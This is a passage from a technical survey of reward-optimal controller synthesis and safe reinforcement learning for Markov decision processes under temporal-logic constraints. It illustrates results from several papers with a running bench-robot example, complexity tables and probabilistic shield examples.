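Suppose every step at the bench costs 1 and each visit to C completes a cycle. "Always check" has $\lambda = 3$. With W as the reference state, $h(W) = 0$ and $h(C) = 1$, because the return to W takes one step. In state W, checking gives $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 - \tfrac12\cdot 3 = 0$, as required. Working gives 1, which is worse by the cost of the step it uses, so "always check" passes the test.

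#### Improving a policy without losing correctness

Their algorithm reaches such a policy by repeated improvement:

1. Build the product and find its accepting end components. Each contains a state that the automaton has to visit infinitely often, and none that it may visit only finitely often.
2. In each component, start with a memoryless policy that visits such an accepting state infinitely often.
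3. Compute $\lambda$ and $h$ for this policy from a system of linear equations, and list the actions in each state that cost least by these numbers.
4. Build a new policy from the listed actions, subject to the condition that it still visits an accepting state infinitely often. If no such policy exists, stop and label the current one "not optimal".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy passes the optimality test.

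Step 4 ensures that every policy in the sequence satisfies the specification almost surely. Each update lowers the average cost per cycle or, if that stays the same, the relative costs $h$. An engineer can stop the computation at any point and still have a correct controller.

Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that has to keep picking up and delivering items, one at a time, forever. The model has 10 states and the automaton 13, but only 31 states of the product are reachable. From one initial policy, the algorithm reduced the average cost per pickup from 330 to 62.4. It needed only two or three updates from each initial policy they tried.

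The condition in step 4 can also stop the search too early. Suppose the bench robot must visit C infinitely often, and its designer wants to minimise the average number of steps between visits to W. "Always check" averages 1.5 steps. The only improvement the algorithm finds is "always work", which averages 1 but never visits C, so the algorithm stops and returns "always check", labelled "not optimal". Yet "10 work steps, then one check" averages 1.05, and a robot whose working periods keep growing reaches 1.

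This example also contradicts one of the paper's guarantees. Ding and colleagues state that the algorithm always finds an optimal policy if every memoryless policy in the component has only one group of states that it keeps revisiting. The bench meets this condition. They assume in their proof that the group contains every state, but under "always work" it contains only W.

*Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* gives an optimal solution for all LTL formulas. Its strategy alternates between two policies, following each for a finite number of steps. The first policy satisfies the specification, and the second has the lowest cost per cycle. If the low-cost phases grow fast enough, the first policy's effect on the long-run average cost shrinks to zero.

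The same method covers models in which the accepting component the robot ends up in depends on chance. Ding and colleagues look for one component that the robot can reach with probability one. The later method minimises the average of the components' lowest costs per cycle, weighted by the probability of ending up in each. It adds an exit to every component, with a cost equal to that component's lowest cost per cycle, and then solves an ordinary shortest-path problem.

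### Discounted reward within a finite set of policies

Under discounting there may be no best correct controller, so an algorithm that returns an "optimal" one has to search a smaller set of controllers. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) considers only policies that are memoryless on the product and choose one fixed action in each state. A finite product has finitely many such policies, so if any are correct, there is a best correct one among them.

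The reward lost to this restriction depends on the model. The bench has two such policies, "always work" and "always check", and only the second is correct. The method would therefore return "always check", which earns a discounted reward of 0, although "50 work steps, then one check" earns 9.99. A designer can recover most of the difference by adding a counter of work steps to the model, which makes the longer strategies memoryless too.

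The method turns the search into a *mixed-integer linear program*, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables limited to 0 or 1. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a variable $y_{sa}$ gives the expected number of times the policy takes $a$ in $s$, with later times discounted. The discounted reward is then $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,y_{sa}$. Linear constraints make the flow out of each state match the flow into it.

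A second set of variables, $x_{sa}$, enforces the specification. The method adds an artificial goal state and gives every accepting transition of the product a fixed chance of leading there. A policy reaches this goal with probability one exactly when it satisfies the specification almost surely, because only a policy that keeps taking accepting transitions is certain to reach the goal. Each $x_{sa}$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ before reaching the goal. The 0-or-1 variables allow only one action per state, which makes $x$ and $y$ describe the same policy.

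In the paper's larger example, a nursery robot has to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger and avoid a danger zone. If it stays beside the baby for more than one step, it must also notify an adult. On a 5-by-4 grid, the product has 1,140 states, and the solver took less than ten minutes. Solving time can depend heavily on the reward. On a 10-by-10 grid, the solver took 46 seconds when the reward beside the baby was 10, and 85 minutes when it was 50.

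### Requiring every possible run to be correct

The specifications so far had to hold almost surely. In *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016) require a parity condition to hold surely and minimise the expected average cost. They treat the environment as adversarial when checking the specification and as random when computing the expected cost. Under this stricter requirement, a controller with finite memory may not even get close to the optimal value.

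No strategy from the bench surely visits C infinitely often, because the door might stay shut. Suppose we add a dock next to W that is always open, where the robot earns nothing, and weaken the specification to $\Box\Diamond\, C \vee \Diamond\Box\,\mathit{docked}$, which means "visit C infinitely often, or eventually stay docked forever." A robot that docks at once and stays there surely satisfies this specification, with a mean payoff of 0.

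The robot can earn far more by working in rounds. In round $i$ it works for a long period and then checks up to $m+i$ times. If the door opens, it visits C and begins the next round, with a longer working period. If the door is shut every time, it docks for good. Every possible run is correct, since the robot either completes infinitely many rounds or docks. The probability that it ever docks is at most

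$$2^{-(m+1)} + 2^{-(m+2)} + 2^{-(m+3)} + \dots = 2^{-m},$$

and if it never docks, its mean payoff is 1. With $m = 10$, its expected mean payoff is therefore at least 0.999.

No surely correct strategy reaches 1. In the run where the robot never finds the door open, it has to dock after finitely many steps. That finite history has positive probability, and the robot earns nothing after it.

A robot with finite memory does much worse. Suppose it has $M$ memory modes and the door stays shut. If it spent more than $M$ steps at W without docking, it would repeat a mode and could then go round the same loop forever, which would be an incorrect run. So at any time the robot has a probability of at least $2^{-M}$ of docking before it next reaches C. Over infinitely many visits it docks with probability one, and its mean payoff is 0.

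The example of Almagor and colleagues has the same structure. Every correct finite-memory strategy has an expected cost of 10, while those with infinite memory can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

| Specification for the bench | Measure | Best value (supremum or minimum) | With finite memory | With infinite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit C infinitely often, almost surely | mean payoff | 1 | arbitrarily close | attained |
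| visit C infinitely often, almost surely | discounted reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 10 | arbitrarily close | arbitrarily close |
| visit C infinitely often, almost surely | steps between visits to C | 3 | attained | attained |
| visit C infinitely often or dock forever, surely | mean payoff | 1 | only 0 | arbitrarily close |

#### Computing the best cost

Almagor and colleagues use the parity convention in which the largest number seen infinitely often must be even. They call an end component *good* if its largest number is even. To find the best cost over all strategies, their algorithm first removes every state from which the controller cannot satisfy the condition surely. It then finds the largest good end components and computes the lowest average cost in each, ignoring the specification. It assigns that cost to every state in the component and a very high cost to all states outside good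 components. Finally, it solves the result as an ordinary MDP.

Ignoring the specification inside a component is valid because a strategy there can work in rounds, as the robot with the dock does. In each round, the strategy follows the lowest-cost policy for a long time and then tries for a limited number of steps to reach a state with the largest even number. If it fails, it switches permanently to a strategy that only satisfies the condition. By allowing more steps in each successive round, it can keep the probability of ever failing as small as desired.

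Strategies with finite memory cannot keep extending the limit, so they need a stronger kind of component. A component is *super-good* if some finite-memory strategy reaches, with probability one, an even number larger than all the component's odd numbers, and any run that never reaches it still satisfies the parity condition. At the bench with the dock, the component containing W and C is good but not super-good, because a robot that stays inside it might find the door shut forever. The dock alone is super-good, so the value for finite memory is 0.

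Both computations take polynomial time apart from solving parity games. If the parity condition only has to hold almost surely, the whole problem takes polynomial time, and good components are enough for both kinds of memory. Requiring sure satisfaction may therefore make the computation harder and lower the reward.

Almagor and colleagues had digital circuits in mind. In one application, they penalise changes in a chip's signals because these changes are the main source of its power consumption. In another, they look for a controller that reads as few sensors as possible on average.

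#### When a failed round costs little

A controller that gives up on a goal can try again later. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) describes a controller that has to satisfy one parity condition surely and a second one almost surely. In round $i$, it tries to reach a certain state for long enough that its chance of success exceeds $1 - 2^{-i}$. If it fails, it visits a backup state once and starts the next round. The backup visit ensures the first condition, but infinitely many backup visits would violate the second.

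The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the controller uses the backup state only finitely often. It therefore meets both requirements exactly. Berthon and colleagues prove that doing so requires infinite memory. The robot with the dock could not reach its supremum because it lost all later reward after a single failed round. Here a failed round leads to one visit to the backup state, which makes no difference in the long run.

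### Retrying, but not forever

An engineer has to build a controller with finite memory, so it matters whether such a controller can attain the best value. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, study this question for games with both chance and an adversary. They consider only finite-memory controllers and require the specification to hold surely. The reward may depend only on which states a run visits infinitely often. A typical example is the probability of satisfying a second, softer specification. This restriction excludes mean payoff and discounted reward.

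Their opening example is a controller that may try something again and again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and the specification allows only finitely many attempts. A controller that stops after $N$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - 2^{-N},$$

which is 0.5 for one attempt and above 0.999 for ten. "Try until it works" would succeed with probability one, but in the run where every attempt fails it would keep trying forever and violate the specification. Every surely correct controller has to stop at some point in that run. The supremum is 1, and none of them attains it.

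In the full example, an adversary decides whether an attempt is a coin toss or succeeds at once. The best value is 1 even if the adversary always picks the coin toss, but then no correct controller attains it. If attempts always succeed at once, the best value is also 1, and a correct controller attains it with a single attempt. Knowing the best value is therefore not enough to tell whether a correct controller can attain it.

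#### Three questions and their difficulty

Yamauchi and Tei distinguish three requests that an engineer might make, and classify them for hard and soft specifications that are both made of *Streett conditions*. These are lists of rules such as "if requests keep coming forever, grants keep coming forever".

| Request | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can a finite controller guarantee a given target? | coNP-complete |
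| Can a finite controller attain the best value, if nobody supplies that value? | P^NP-complete |
| What is the best value, as an exact fraction? | FP^NP-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. P^NP contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by calling a solver for NP problems, where each call may depend on the results of earlier ones. FP^NP is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or other output. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class.

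For the first request, a short proof of "no" has to rule out infinitely many controllers at once. Yamauchi and Tei use one memoryless adversary strategy and an upper bound on the value from each state. They have to choose the strategy carefully, because fixing the adversary's moves may make more controllers count as surely correct. In the retry example, fixing the adversary to immediate success would make the value 1 attainable when it was not before. They prove that some memoryless adversary strategy preserves both the value and whether a finite controller attains it, from every state in the winning region.

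An algorithm can solve the other two problems by repeatedly solving the first. It finds the best value by binary search, checking at each step whether a finite controller can guarantee the current target. The value is a fraction with few enough digits that the search takes polynomially many steps. A final check with the exact value as the target shows whether a finite controller attains it. Yamauchi and Tei also prove that deciding whether the optimum is attained is not in coNP unless NP equals coNP.

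Someone who already has a correct controller usually needs only the first request. They can set the target a little above what their controller guarantees, without knowing the best value or whether any controller attains it.

Computing the exact value is equally hard in stochastic Streett games with no hard specification, so the hard specification is not the only source of difficulty. For parity conditions, the first two requests become easier if at least one of the two specifications has a fixed number of priorities. Both requests are then in NP ∩ coNP, like the problems of Almagor and colleagues.

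#### How much memory an optimum needs

Yamauchi and Tei also bound the memory that a controller needs when a finite one can attain the optimum. Let $n$ be the number of states in the winning region. Let $Q$ be the product of the denominators of the transition probabilities there, with one common denominator for each chance state. Let $R$ be the smallest whole number that turns all the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, into whole numbers when multiplied by it. Then a single controller with

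$$2^{O(n\log(n+1))}\cdot Q\,(1+\log R)$$

memory modes satisfies the specification surely from the whole winning region. It also attains the best value from every state where any finite controller can.

A variant of the retry example shows why $Q$ and $R$ matter. The adversary chooses between a safe reward of $1 - 1/R$ for the controller and a series of attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $1/Q$. To guarantee the safe reward in both cases, the controller needs enough attempts, $j$, that

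$$\left(1-\frac1Q\right)^{j} \le \frac1R .$$

For $Q = 100$ and $R = 1{,}000$, it needs 688. Each attempt needs its own memory mode, because a controller that returned to an earlier mode after a series of failures could repeat that series forever.

The bound proves that such a controller exists but gives no efficient way to build one. $Q$ can also be very large because it is a product. Ten chance states with probabilities in hundredths can give $Q = 100^{10} = 10^{20}$.

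## Learning unknown rewards and probabilities without breaking the specification

The methods for finding a best correct controller require the model's probabilities and rewards. An engineer with a correct but slow controller often knows neither. The system then has to learn them by acting, and those actions must also satisfy the specification.

Křetínský and colleagues proved what a learner can achieve in this situation when the specification is a parity condition and the aim is a high mean payoff. They gave their algorithms in the proofs and ran no experiments. They report that Wen and Topcu studied a related problem in 2016, with discounted reward and specifications of the form "visit infinitely often".

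### What the learner has to know in advance

The learner starts with the support, which is the set of possible next states for each state and action, but not the transition probabilities or rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner observes a transition's exact reward the first time the transition occurs. The learner also starts with a lower bound $\pi_{\min} > 0$ on the probability of every possible transition.

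A learner that knows the support, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability, can learn the rewards and exact probabilities without violating the specification. It can compute the winning region, the end components and a correct controller from the support before its first step, and it can delete every losing state.

The learner uses the bound $\pi_{\min}$ to determine how long to explore before its estimates are probably good enough to optimize the reward. If the engineer sets the bound to 0.1 for a door that opens one time in a thousand, the learner may stop exploring too early and settle for a strategy with poor reward. It will still satisfy the specification, because that part of the proof depends only on the support, the set of transitions with nonzero probability.

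Křetínský and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic. Engineers may have watched a system long enough to know what can happen in it, or they may have a model whose probabilities they don't trust.

#### How accurate the estimates must be

Let $n$ be the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. Suppose that the estimated model has the right support and rewards, and that every estimated probability is within

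$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon\,\pi_{\min}}{24\,n}$$

of the true one. Any memoryless, deterministic strategy that is optimal in the estimated model then has an expected mean payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the real one. To reach this accuracy for all probabilities at once, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, it is enough to try each action in each state

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2n^2m/\gamma)}{2\eta^2}$$

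times.

Suppose the rewards change so that working at the bench earns 0.3 per step and each successful check earns 1. The robot doesn't know either reward or how often the door is open. If the true probability that the door is open is 0.5, "always check" earns 1 every three steps on average, so its mean payoff is 0.33, slightly better than the 0.30 for always working. The robot ranks the two correctly if its estimate of that probability is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The chance that it ranks them wrongly is 7% after 100 checks and about 3 in a million after 1,000.

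The general formula is far more conservative. For a payoff within 0.01 of the best, with 99% confidence and $\pi_{\min} = 0.1$, it requires about nine billion tries of each action. Collecting these tries can take exponentially many steps in $n$, because a robot that moves at random may need that long to reach a remote state. The formula proves that a finite amount of exploring is enough, but the amount it gives is too large to be useful for planning an experiment.

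### The almost-sure algorithm

Take a model that forms a single end component, with every state in the winning region. An end component is *good* if the smallest number in it is even. (Almagor and colleagues use the same word with the largest number.) Such a model always contains at least one good component, which may be smaller than the whole. The algorithm for almost-sure satisfaction works as follows:

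1. Explore for a fixed number of steps by choosing uniformly at random among the available actions, and record what happens.
2. Estimate the probabilities and rewards. For each good component, compute the best mean payoff under these estimates, ignoring the specification, and choose the component with the highest value.
3. Explore until the system reaches the chosen component.
4. Inside it, explore again to refine the estimates. Then repeat forever: follow the strategy with the best estimated payoff for $O$ steps, and explore within the component for $n$ steps.

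Exploration before the final loop cannot break the specification, because it never leaves the winning region and ends after finitely many steps with probability one, and a parity condition ignores any finite beginning of a run. In the loop, each exploring phase has a fixed positive chance of reaching the component's smallest number, so by the argument from repeated turns the system reaches it infinitely often. Random exploration thus takes the role that the initial controller had in the switching schedules. At the bench, a two-step exploring phase from W reaches C with probability 7/16.

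Estimates that are wrong by chance affect only the reward. If a robot wrongly estimates that the door hardly ever opens, it will work for $O$ steps, explore for two, and start again. It still visits C infinitely often with probability one, but earns about 0.30 instead of 0.33.

For any $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$, the engineer can compute phase lengths such that the system satisfies the specification with probability one and, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, has a mean payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any almost-surely correct strategy can achieve. This guarantee applies to the payoff of a single run. Reinforcement learning theory more often bounds the expected payoff, which can be high even if a few runs go very badly.

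The initial controller is one of the strategies in this comparison, so in a model with a single end component, the learner does at least as well as that controller in the long run, up to $\varepsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The theorem does not bound the reward the learner loses while it explores.

The controller needs only finite memory. It rounds the rewards it observes to a fixed number of digits, so only finitely many records of the exploration phase are possible, and it can store a strategy for each. After exploration, it needs to track only which strategy it chose and its position in the current phase.

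### Learning forever in a good component

A learner with finite memory must stop refining its estimates at some point, and there is always some chance that they are badly wrong when it does. Křetínský and colleagues prove that, even without a specification, such a learner can at best guarantee near-optimal performance with high probability.

With infinite memory, the learner can do better if the whole model is a single good component. In round $i$, it explores for $L_i$ steps, then optimises for $O_i$ steps by following the strategy that is best according to all its data so far. Later rounds improve the estimates and allow longer optimising phases. Each optimising phase must be long enough to outweigh all earlier steps, the time the strategy takes to settle to its long-run average, and the exploration at the start of the next round.

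Křetínský and colleagues choose the lengths so that, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-i}$, the average reward since the start stays within $2^{-i}$ of the best value throughout round $i$. The best value is the most the learner could guarantee if it had known the model from the start. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many rounds miss this bound, and the mean payoff is at least the best value. The specification also holds with probability one, because every round contains at least $n$ exploring steps.

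### The sure algorithm

For sure satisfaction, the learner must also give up at some point, like the robot with the dock. That robot's specification, "visit C infinitely often, or eventually stay docked forever", corresponds to the numbers 0 for C, 1 for W and 2 for the dock. If the robot can also leave the dock, the whole model is one good component, and the robot can surely satisfy the specification from every state by docking forever.

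The learner runs the same growing rounds as before, but a monitor sets a series of deadlines for visits to C. Each deadline allows a certain number of exploring phases. If they all pass without a visit to C, the initial controller takes over permanently and docks.

Suppose the learner knows that $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.3. Each exploring phase of three steps then reaches C with probability at least 0.1, wherever it starts. The chance that 73 phases in a row miss C is at most $2^{-11}$, and for 79 phases it is at most $2^{-12}$. If the deadlines keep growing in this way, the chances of missing them add up to at most $2^{-10}$, which is less than 0.001.

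As in the known model, every possible run is correct. With probability above 0.999, the robot meets every deadline, in which case it earns the best mean payoff in the whole model. It cannot earn this payoff with probability one, just as no surely correct strategy could in the known model.

If the model is a single end component but not a good one, the algorithm must also limit the time it spends exploring before it enters a good component. It explores for a fixed number of steps, chooses the good component with the best estimated payoff, and explores for another fixed number of steps to reach it. Once inside, it uses the deadlines. It switches permanently to the initial controller if it doesn't reach the component in time, or if some transition in the support hasn't occurred by the end of the first exploration phase. The support is known, so the algorithm can check for missing transitions.

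The table lists the guarantees for models in which every state satisfies the specification in the required sense.

| Model | Specification holds | Memory | Mean payoff | With probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one good end component | almost surely | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best | at least $1-\gamma$ |
| one good end component | almost surely | infinite | the best | 1 |
| one good end component | surely | infinite | the best | at least $1-\gamma$ |
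| one end component, not good | almost surely | finite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best | at least $1-\gamma$ |
| one end component, not good | surely | infinite | within $\varepsilon$ of the best | at least $1-\gamma$ |

In a good component, "the best" means the best of all strategies, correct or not, while in the last two rows it means the supremum over the correct strategies.

### When learning has to stop

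In a component that isn't good, more memory doesn't improve the guarantee. Křetínský and colleagues prove this with an example in which a state with the number 1 separates two groups of states. The groups could be two workshops, and the state between them a corridor that the robot may enter only finitely often. In each workshop, a job succeeds with an unknown probability and earns 1 if it does.

Suppose the robot tries the same number of jobs in each workshop and then stays in the one with more successes.

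| Success rates | Jobs tried in each workshop | Chance of choosing the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 100 | about 8% |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1,000 | about 3 in a million |
| 0.5 and 0.501 | 1,000 | about 48% |

The chance of a wrong choice never reaches zero, so no strategy can guarantee a near-optimal payoff with probability one. The last row shows why no strategy can guarantee the optimal payoff with high probability either. For any number of jobs, there are success rates so close together that the choice is little better than a coin toss. A wrong choice then barely lowers the payoff, so a near-optimal payoff with high probability remains possible.

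The robot can't avoid the problem by continuing until the difference is clear. If the workshops are equally good, it might cross the corridor forever and violate the specification. A strategy that is correct for all possible success rates must therefore eventually stop crossing even when the rates are equal. When they differ by a tiny amount, the robot will behave almost the same way because it doesn't have time to detect the difference.

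The limit applies only to the choice between workshops. Once the robot has settled in one, it can keep learning there indefinitely.

### Models with one-way doors

Many models have several end components, with moves between them that the controller can't undo. In these models, the almost-sure algorithm follows the initial controller until it enters an end component that contains a good component. It then stays in that end component and learns there.

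The guarantee applies to each wing separately. Of the runs that end up in a given wing, at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ have a mean payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in that wing. Since a better wing may lie behind the next door, the learner can end up with a lower mean payoff than the initial controller, which might have gone on to that wing.

Křetínský and colleagues leave open how to choose between unknown wings. They suggest treating it as a version of the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller has a map but discovers which roads are blocked only along the way.

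Under sure satisfaction, when the learner gives up in one wing, the initial controller may carry the system into another. The algorithm then starts learning again, unless it has already visited that wing. If it kept using the initial controller instead, the guarantee for the new wing could fail, even though few runs reach this point. Suppose that 1% of runs give up in wing A, that the initial controller takes them to wing B, and that no other runs enter B. All the runs that end in B could then have a poor payoff.

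### Methods that satisfy the specification only in the limit

Much of the later work on reward under LTL constraints starts without a correct controller. The learner must discover how to satisfy the specification and how to earn reward, so its mistakes can affect both.

#### Learning in a simulator

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method with guarantees on both. The learner can simulate any action from any state as often as needed. It knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities but not which transitions are possible, so it first samples every action until it has probably seen every possible outcome. It then finds the accepting end components, plans a low-cost strategy inside each, and plans a route to them. Within a component, it mixes in a very small share of random actions so that the system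 keeps visiting the required states at almost no extra cost.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy it returns satisfies the formula with a probability within $\varepsilon_\varphi$ of the maximum, and its cost is within $\varepsilon_V$ of the lowest among policies that achieve that maximum. The specification therefore has an error margin, whereas in the algorithms of Křetínský and colleagues, which are given the support, only the reward has one.

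Actions are unrestricted during sampling. This is harmless in a simulator, but it rules out learning on the real system if the specification has to hold there.

In the experiments, a Pacman-like player had to collect food and always avoid a ghost. The learned policy's chance of success approached 1 much faster than that of a Q-learning method. Learning the policy took about 11 samples per state-action pair, whereas the theory requires about 350 just to find the end components. Voloshin and colleagues also warn that on a task such as walking between two rooms forever, the returned policy may take exponentially long to complete one loop, because the formula sets no deadline.

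#### Rewarding partial progress

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) extend the problem to continuous states and actions, using a neural network as the learner. To the ordinary reward they add a reward for satisfying the formula, weighted by $\lambda$. This second reward arrives only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, which may take a long and precise series of actions, so the learner tends to collect the ordinary reward and never discover the other.

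The remedy is to reward partial progress. Before training, the method lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each episode, it picks the route along which the learner got furthest and gives an equal share of the reward for each step completed. If the task is to visit red, green and yellow regions, a learner that reaches only red and green receives 1/3 for each. The method rewards each step only once per round, so the learner gains nothing by repeating the first one.

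The theorem guarantees that if the weight $\lambda$ is large enough, the policy that maximises the combined reward satisfies the formula with nearly the highest possible probability. The required weight depends on the gap between the best policies and the rest, which is usually unknown, so Shah and colleagues tune it by hand. The theorem doesn't cover the policies tried during training, or a final policy that doesn't maximise the combined reward.

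In one test, the learner had to keep visiting three coloured regions and never enter a blue one, while small purple regions paid the ordinary reward. The weight made a large difference:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Completed rounds per run | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

With a weight of 200 or less, the learner gave up the specification for more reward. A designer who wants to keep a correct controller correct can't accept this, even temporarily. The learner completed about two to three rounds per run when it was rewarded for partial progress, but without those rewards it completed none in any of the three test environments, even at the best weight found for it. The formula prohibited entering the blue region, but nothing stopped the learner from doing so during training.

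#### Learning which actions are safe

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains one neural network to predict the reward of each action and another to predict how close the rest of the run will come to breaking a safety rule. The learner chooses only among actions whose predicted safety is above a threshold.

This method resembles a shield, but it learns its list of safe actions from experience, which may include violations, whereas a shield's list comes from a model and is correct from the start. The safety rule is therefore guaranteed to hold only once the networks have converged to the optimum. The method outperformed earlier ones on a range of simulated control tasks, and the researchers also used it on a robot arm that had to reach goals inside a cluttered cabinet.

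#### Average reward without restarts

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem closest to that of Křetínský and colleagues. Its learner also maximises mean payoff among the policies most likely to satisfy a specification. The learner is *model-free*, meaning it learns the value of actions without estimating probabilities. It learns in one uninterrupted run, whereas most methods restart the system many times.

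The method covers *absolute liveness* specifications, which remain satisfied when any finite sequence is added to the start of a satisfying run. "Visit C infinitely often" and "eventually, always docked" qualify, but "never enter the hole" does not. The controller must also be able to get from every state in the model to every other, so the model can't contain a pit that the controller can't leave. Under these two conditions, the controller can recover from any finite series of mistakes.

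The learner has an extra bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the learner collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability $\beta$. While the bit is 1, the learner receives a penalty at every step until the automaton takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. At the bench with its original rewards, the best policy is to work while the bit is 0 and check while it is 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the robot works for 20 steps on average between its attempts to reach C, and its mean payoff is about 0.87.

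The learner may also reset the automaton's state or the extra bit, for a large penalty. Resets are necessary because the product can have parts that the learner cannot leave, even if the original model has none. For example, an automaton for "eventually always $a$, or eventually never $a$" may have to commit to one of the two, and without resets the learner could not undo an early mistake.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that for a small enough $\beta$ and a large enough reset cost, every policy that maximises this modified reward satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and has a mean payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They also state that the payoff becomes exactly optimal if the learned policy lowers $\beta$ towards zero over time.

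The second theorem also requires the values of $\beta$ to have an infinite sum. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their sum is finite, so with probability one the bit switches to 1 only finitely often. The bench robot then works forever, which violates the specification because its visits must never stop. The values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also tend to zero, but their sum is infinite, so the bit keeps switching. The policy wrapper of Bolychev and colleagues instead needed a finite sum, because it had to prevent the learner from acting forever.

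In experiments on seven small models with 2 to 28 states, the learned policies satisfied the specification with probability one, and their average rewards were close to the best possible. On one model that is almost the same as the bench, the learned policy earned 0.999 out of 1. In separate tests without an ordinary reward, Kazemi and colleagues compared the method with two older ones that rely on restarts. They tried 200 random settings of each method on each example, with 10 million training steps and no restarts. The older methods failed under every setting on many examples, while the new method succeeded on every example under some settings, though not all.

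### Whether a model-free learner can keep the guarantee throughout

Model-free learners can already learn without breaking a safety specification. The Q-learning algorithm of Wen and colleagues chooses only from a list of safe actions, and a shield gives the same protection to a neural network. The engineer still needs a model to compute the list or the shield, but the learner does not use the model.

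For tasks such as driving a system to a goal and keeping it there, the policy wrapper preserves the fallback policy's guarantee while using a neural network and no model of the system. It gives no guarantee about reward.

For general parity specifications with a near-optimal mean payoff, Křetínský and colleagues left model-free algorithms to future work, and none of the four later methods provides one. Kazemi and colleagues come closest, but their convergence result requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. A learner that does this satisfies a "visit infinitely often" specification throughout training, but only because it keeps exploring. A policy taken from it too early may work at the bench forever and violate the specification. For "eventually, always docked", the endless exploration itself violates the specification.

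In a single good end component, a model-free learner could replace the estimated model in the almost-sure algorithm. The specification would still hold with probability one as long as the short exploring phases continued, because the proof of this doesn't depend on what the learner does between them. The bound on the payoff would need a new proof, because the existing one depends on the accuracy of the estimated probabilities.

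## Specifications that hold with a stated probability

For some systems, no controller satisfies the specification with probability one. A gust can bring down a drone however good its controller is. An engineer may then require that the specification hold with probability at least 0.99, which allows at most a 1% chance of violation. Such a limit can also be useful where a perfectly safe controller exists. On the icy floor, the safe route to the goal takes six moves. The route straight across the ice takes two and has a 1% risk of ending in the hole, so a 1% limit allows the robot to take it.

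The robot may cross only once, because two crossings carry a risk of $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%. The same move from the same cell is therefore acceptable on the first crossing but not on the second. The allowed probability of violation, $\varepsilon$, limits the total risk over the run, so whether the controller may take an action depends on the risk it has already taken. A robot that kept crossing forever would fall in with probability one, so no limit below 100% allows unlimited crossings.

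The exact probability of each outcome now matters, as well as which outcomes are possible. If the limit on the chance of violation is 0.1%, the robot can accept a one-in-a-billion chance of slipping but not a 1% chance.

Random choices can also earn more than fixed ones. With a limit of 0.5%, the robot can choose between the two routes by tossing a fair coin, and it then needs four moves on average. If it had to fix its route in advance, it could only take the long one.

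### Two risks that exceed the budget together

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that we can picture as a drone flight. The flight has two stages and a landing. In each stage, the drone can take a safe route or a short cut with a 10% risk of crashing. The landing has an unavoidable 10% risk of crashing. The limit on the crash risk for the whole flight is 20%.

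| First stage | Second stage | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| safe route | safe route | 0.10 |
| short cut | safe route | $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ |
| safe route | short cut | $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ |
| short cut | short cut | $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$ |

Either shortcut is acceptable alone, but the two together exceed the limit. A list of allowed actions for each state can't express this. If the list includes both shortcuts, it permits a risk of 0.271, and if it leaves one out, it rules out an acceptable flight.

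Some earlier shields for probabilistic safety nevertheless evaluate each action from the current state alone. The *δ-shield*, which Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2020, divides the lowest crash probability achievable before an action by the lowest achievable after it, and blocks the action if the ratio is below a chosen number δ. In both stages, a short cut raises the lowest achievable probability from 0.10 to 0.19, so the ratio is 0.53. A δ below 0.53 therefore allows both short cuts and a δ above it blocks both, so no setting enforces the 20% limit while allowing one short cut.

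If the system can avoid all risk, the ratio for any risky action is 0, and the shield blocks it whatever the value of δ. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which has no guarantee either.

### Why a shield must block some acceptable policies

A shield that remembers the whole history can enforce the limit in the drone example. In general, however, even such a shield cannot enforce a limit without blocking some acceptable policies.

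Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right corridor. In either corridor it can stop or drive on, and driving on always causes a collision. The probability of collision may be at most 50%. A policy that drives on only in the left corridor meets this limit, as does one that drives on only in the right, but a policy that drives on in both always collides.

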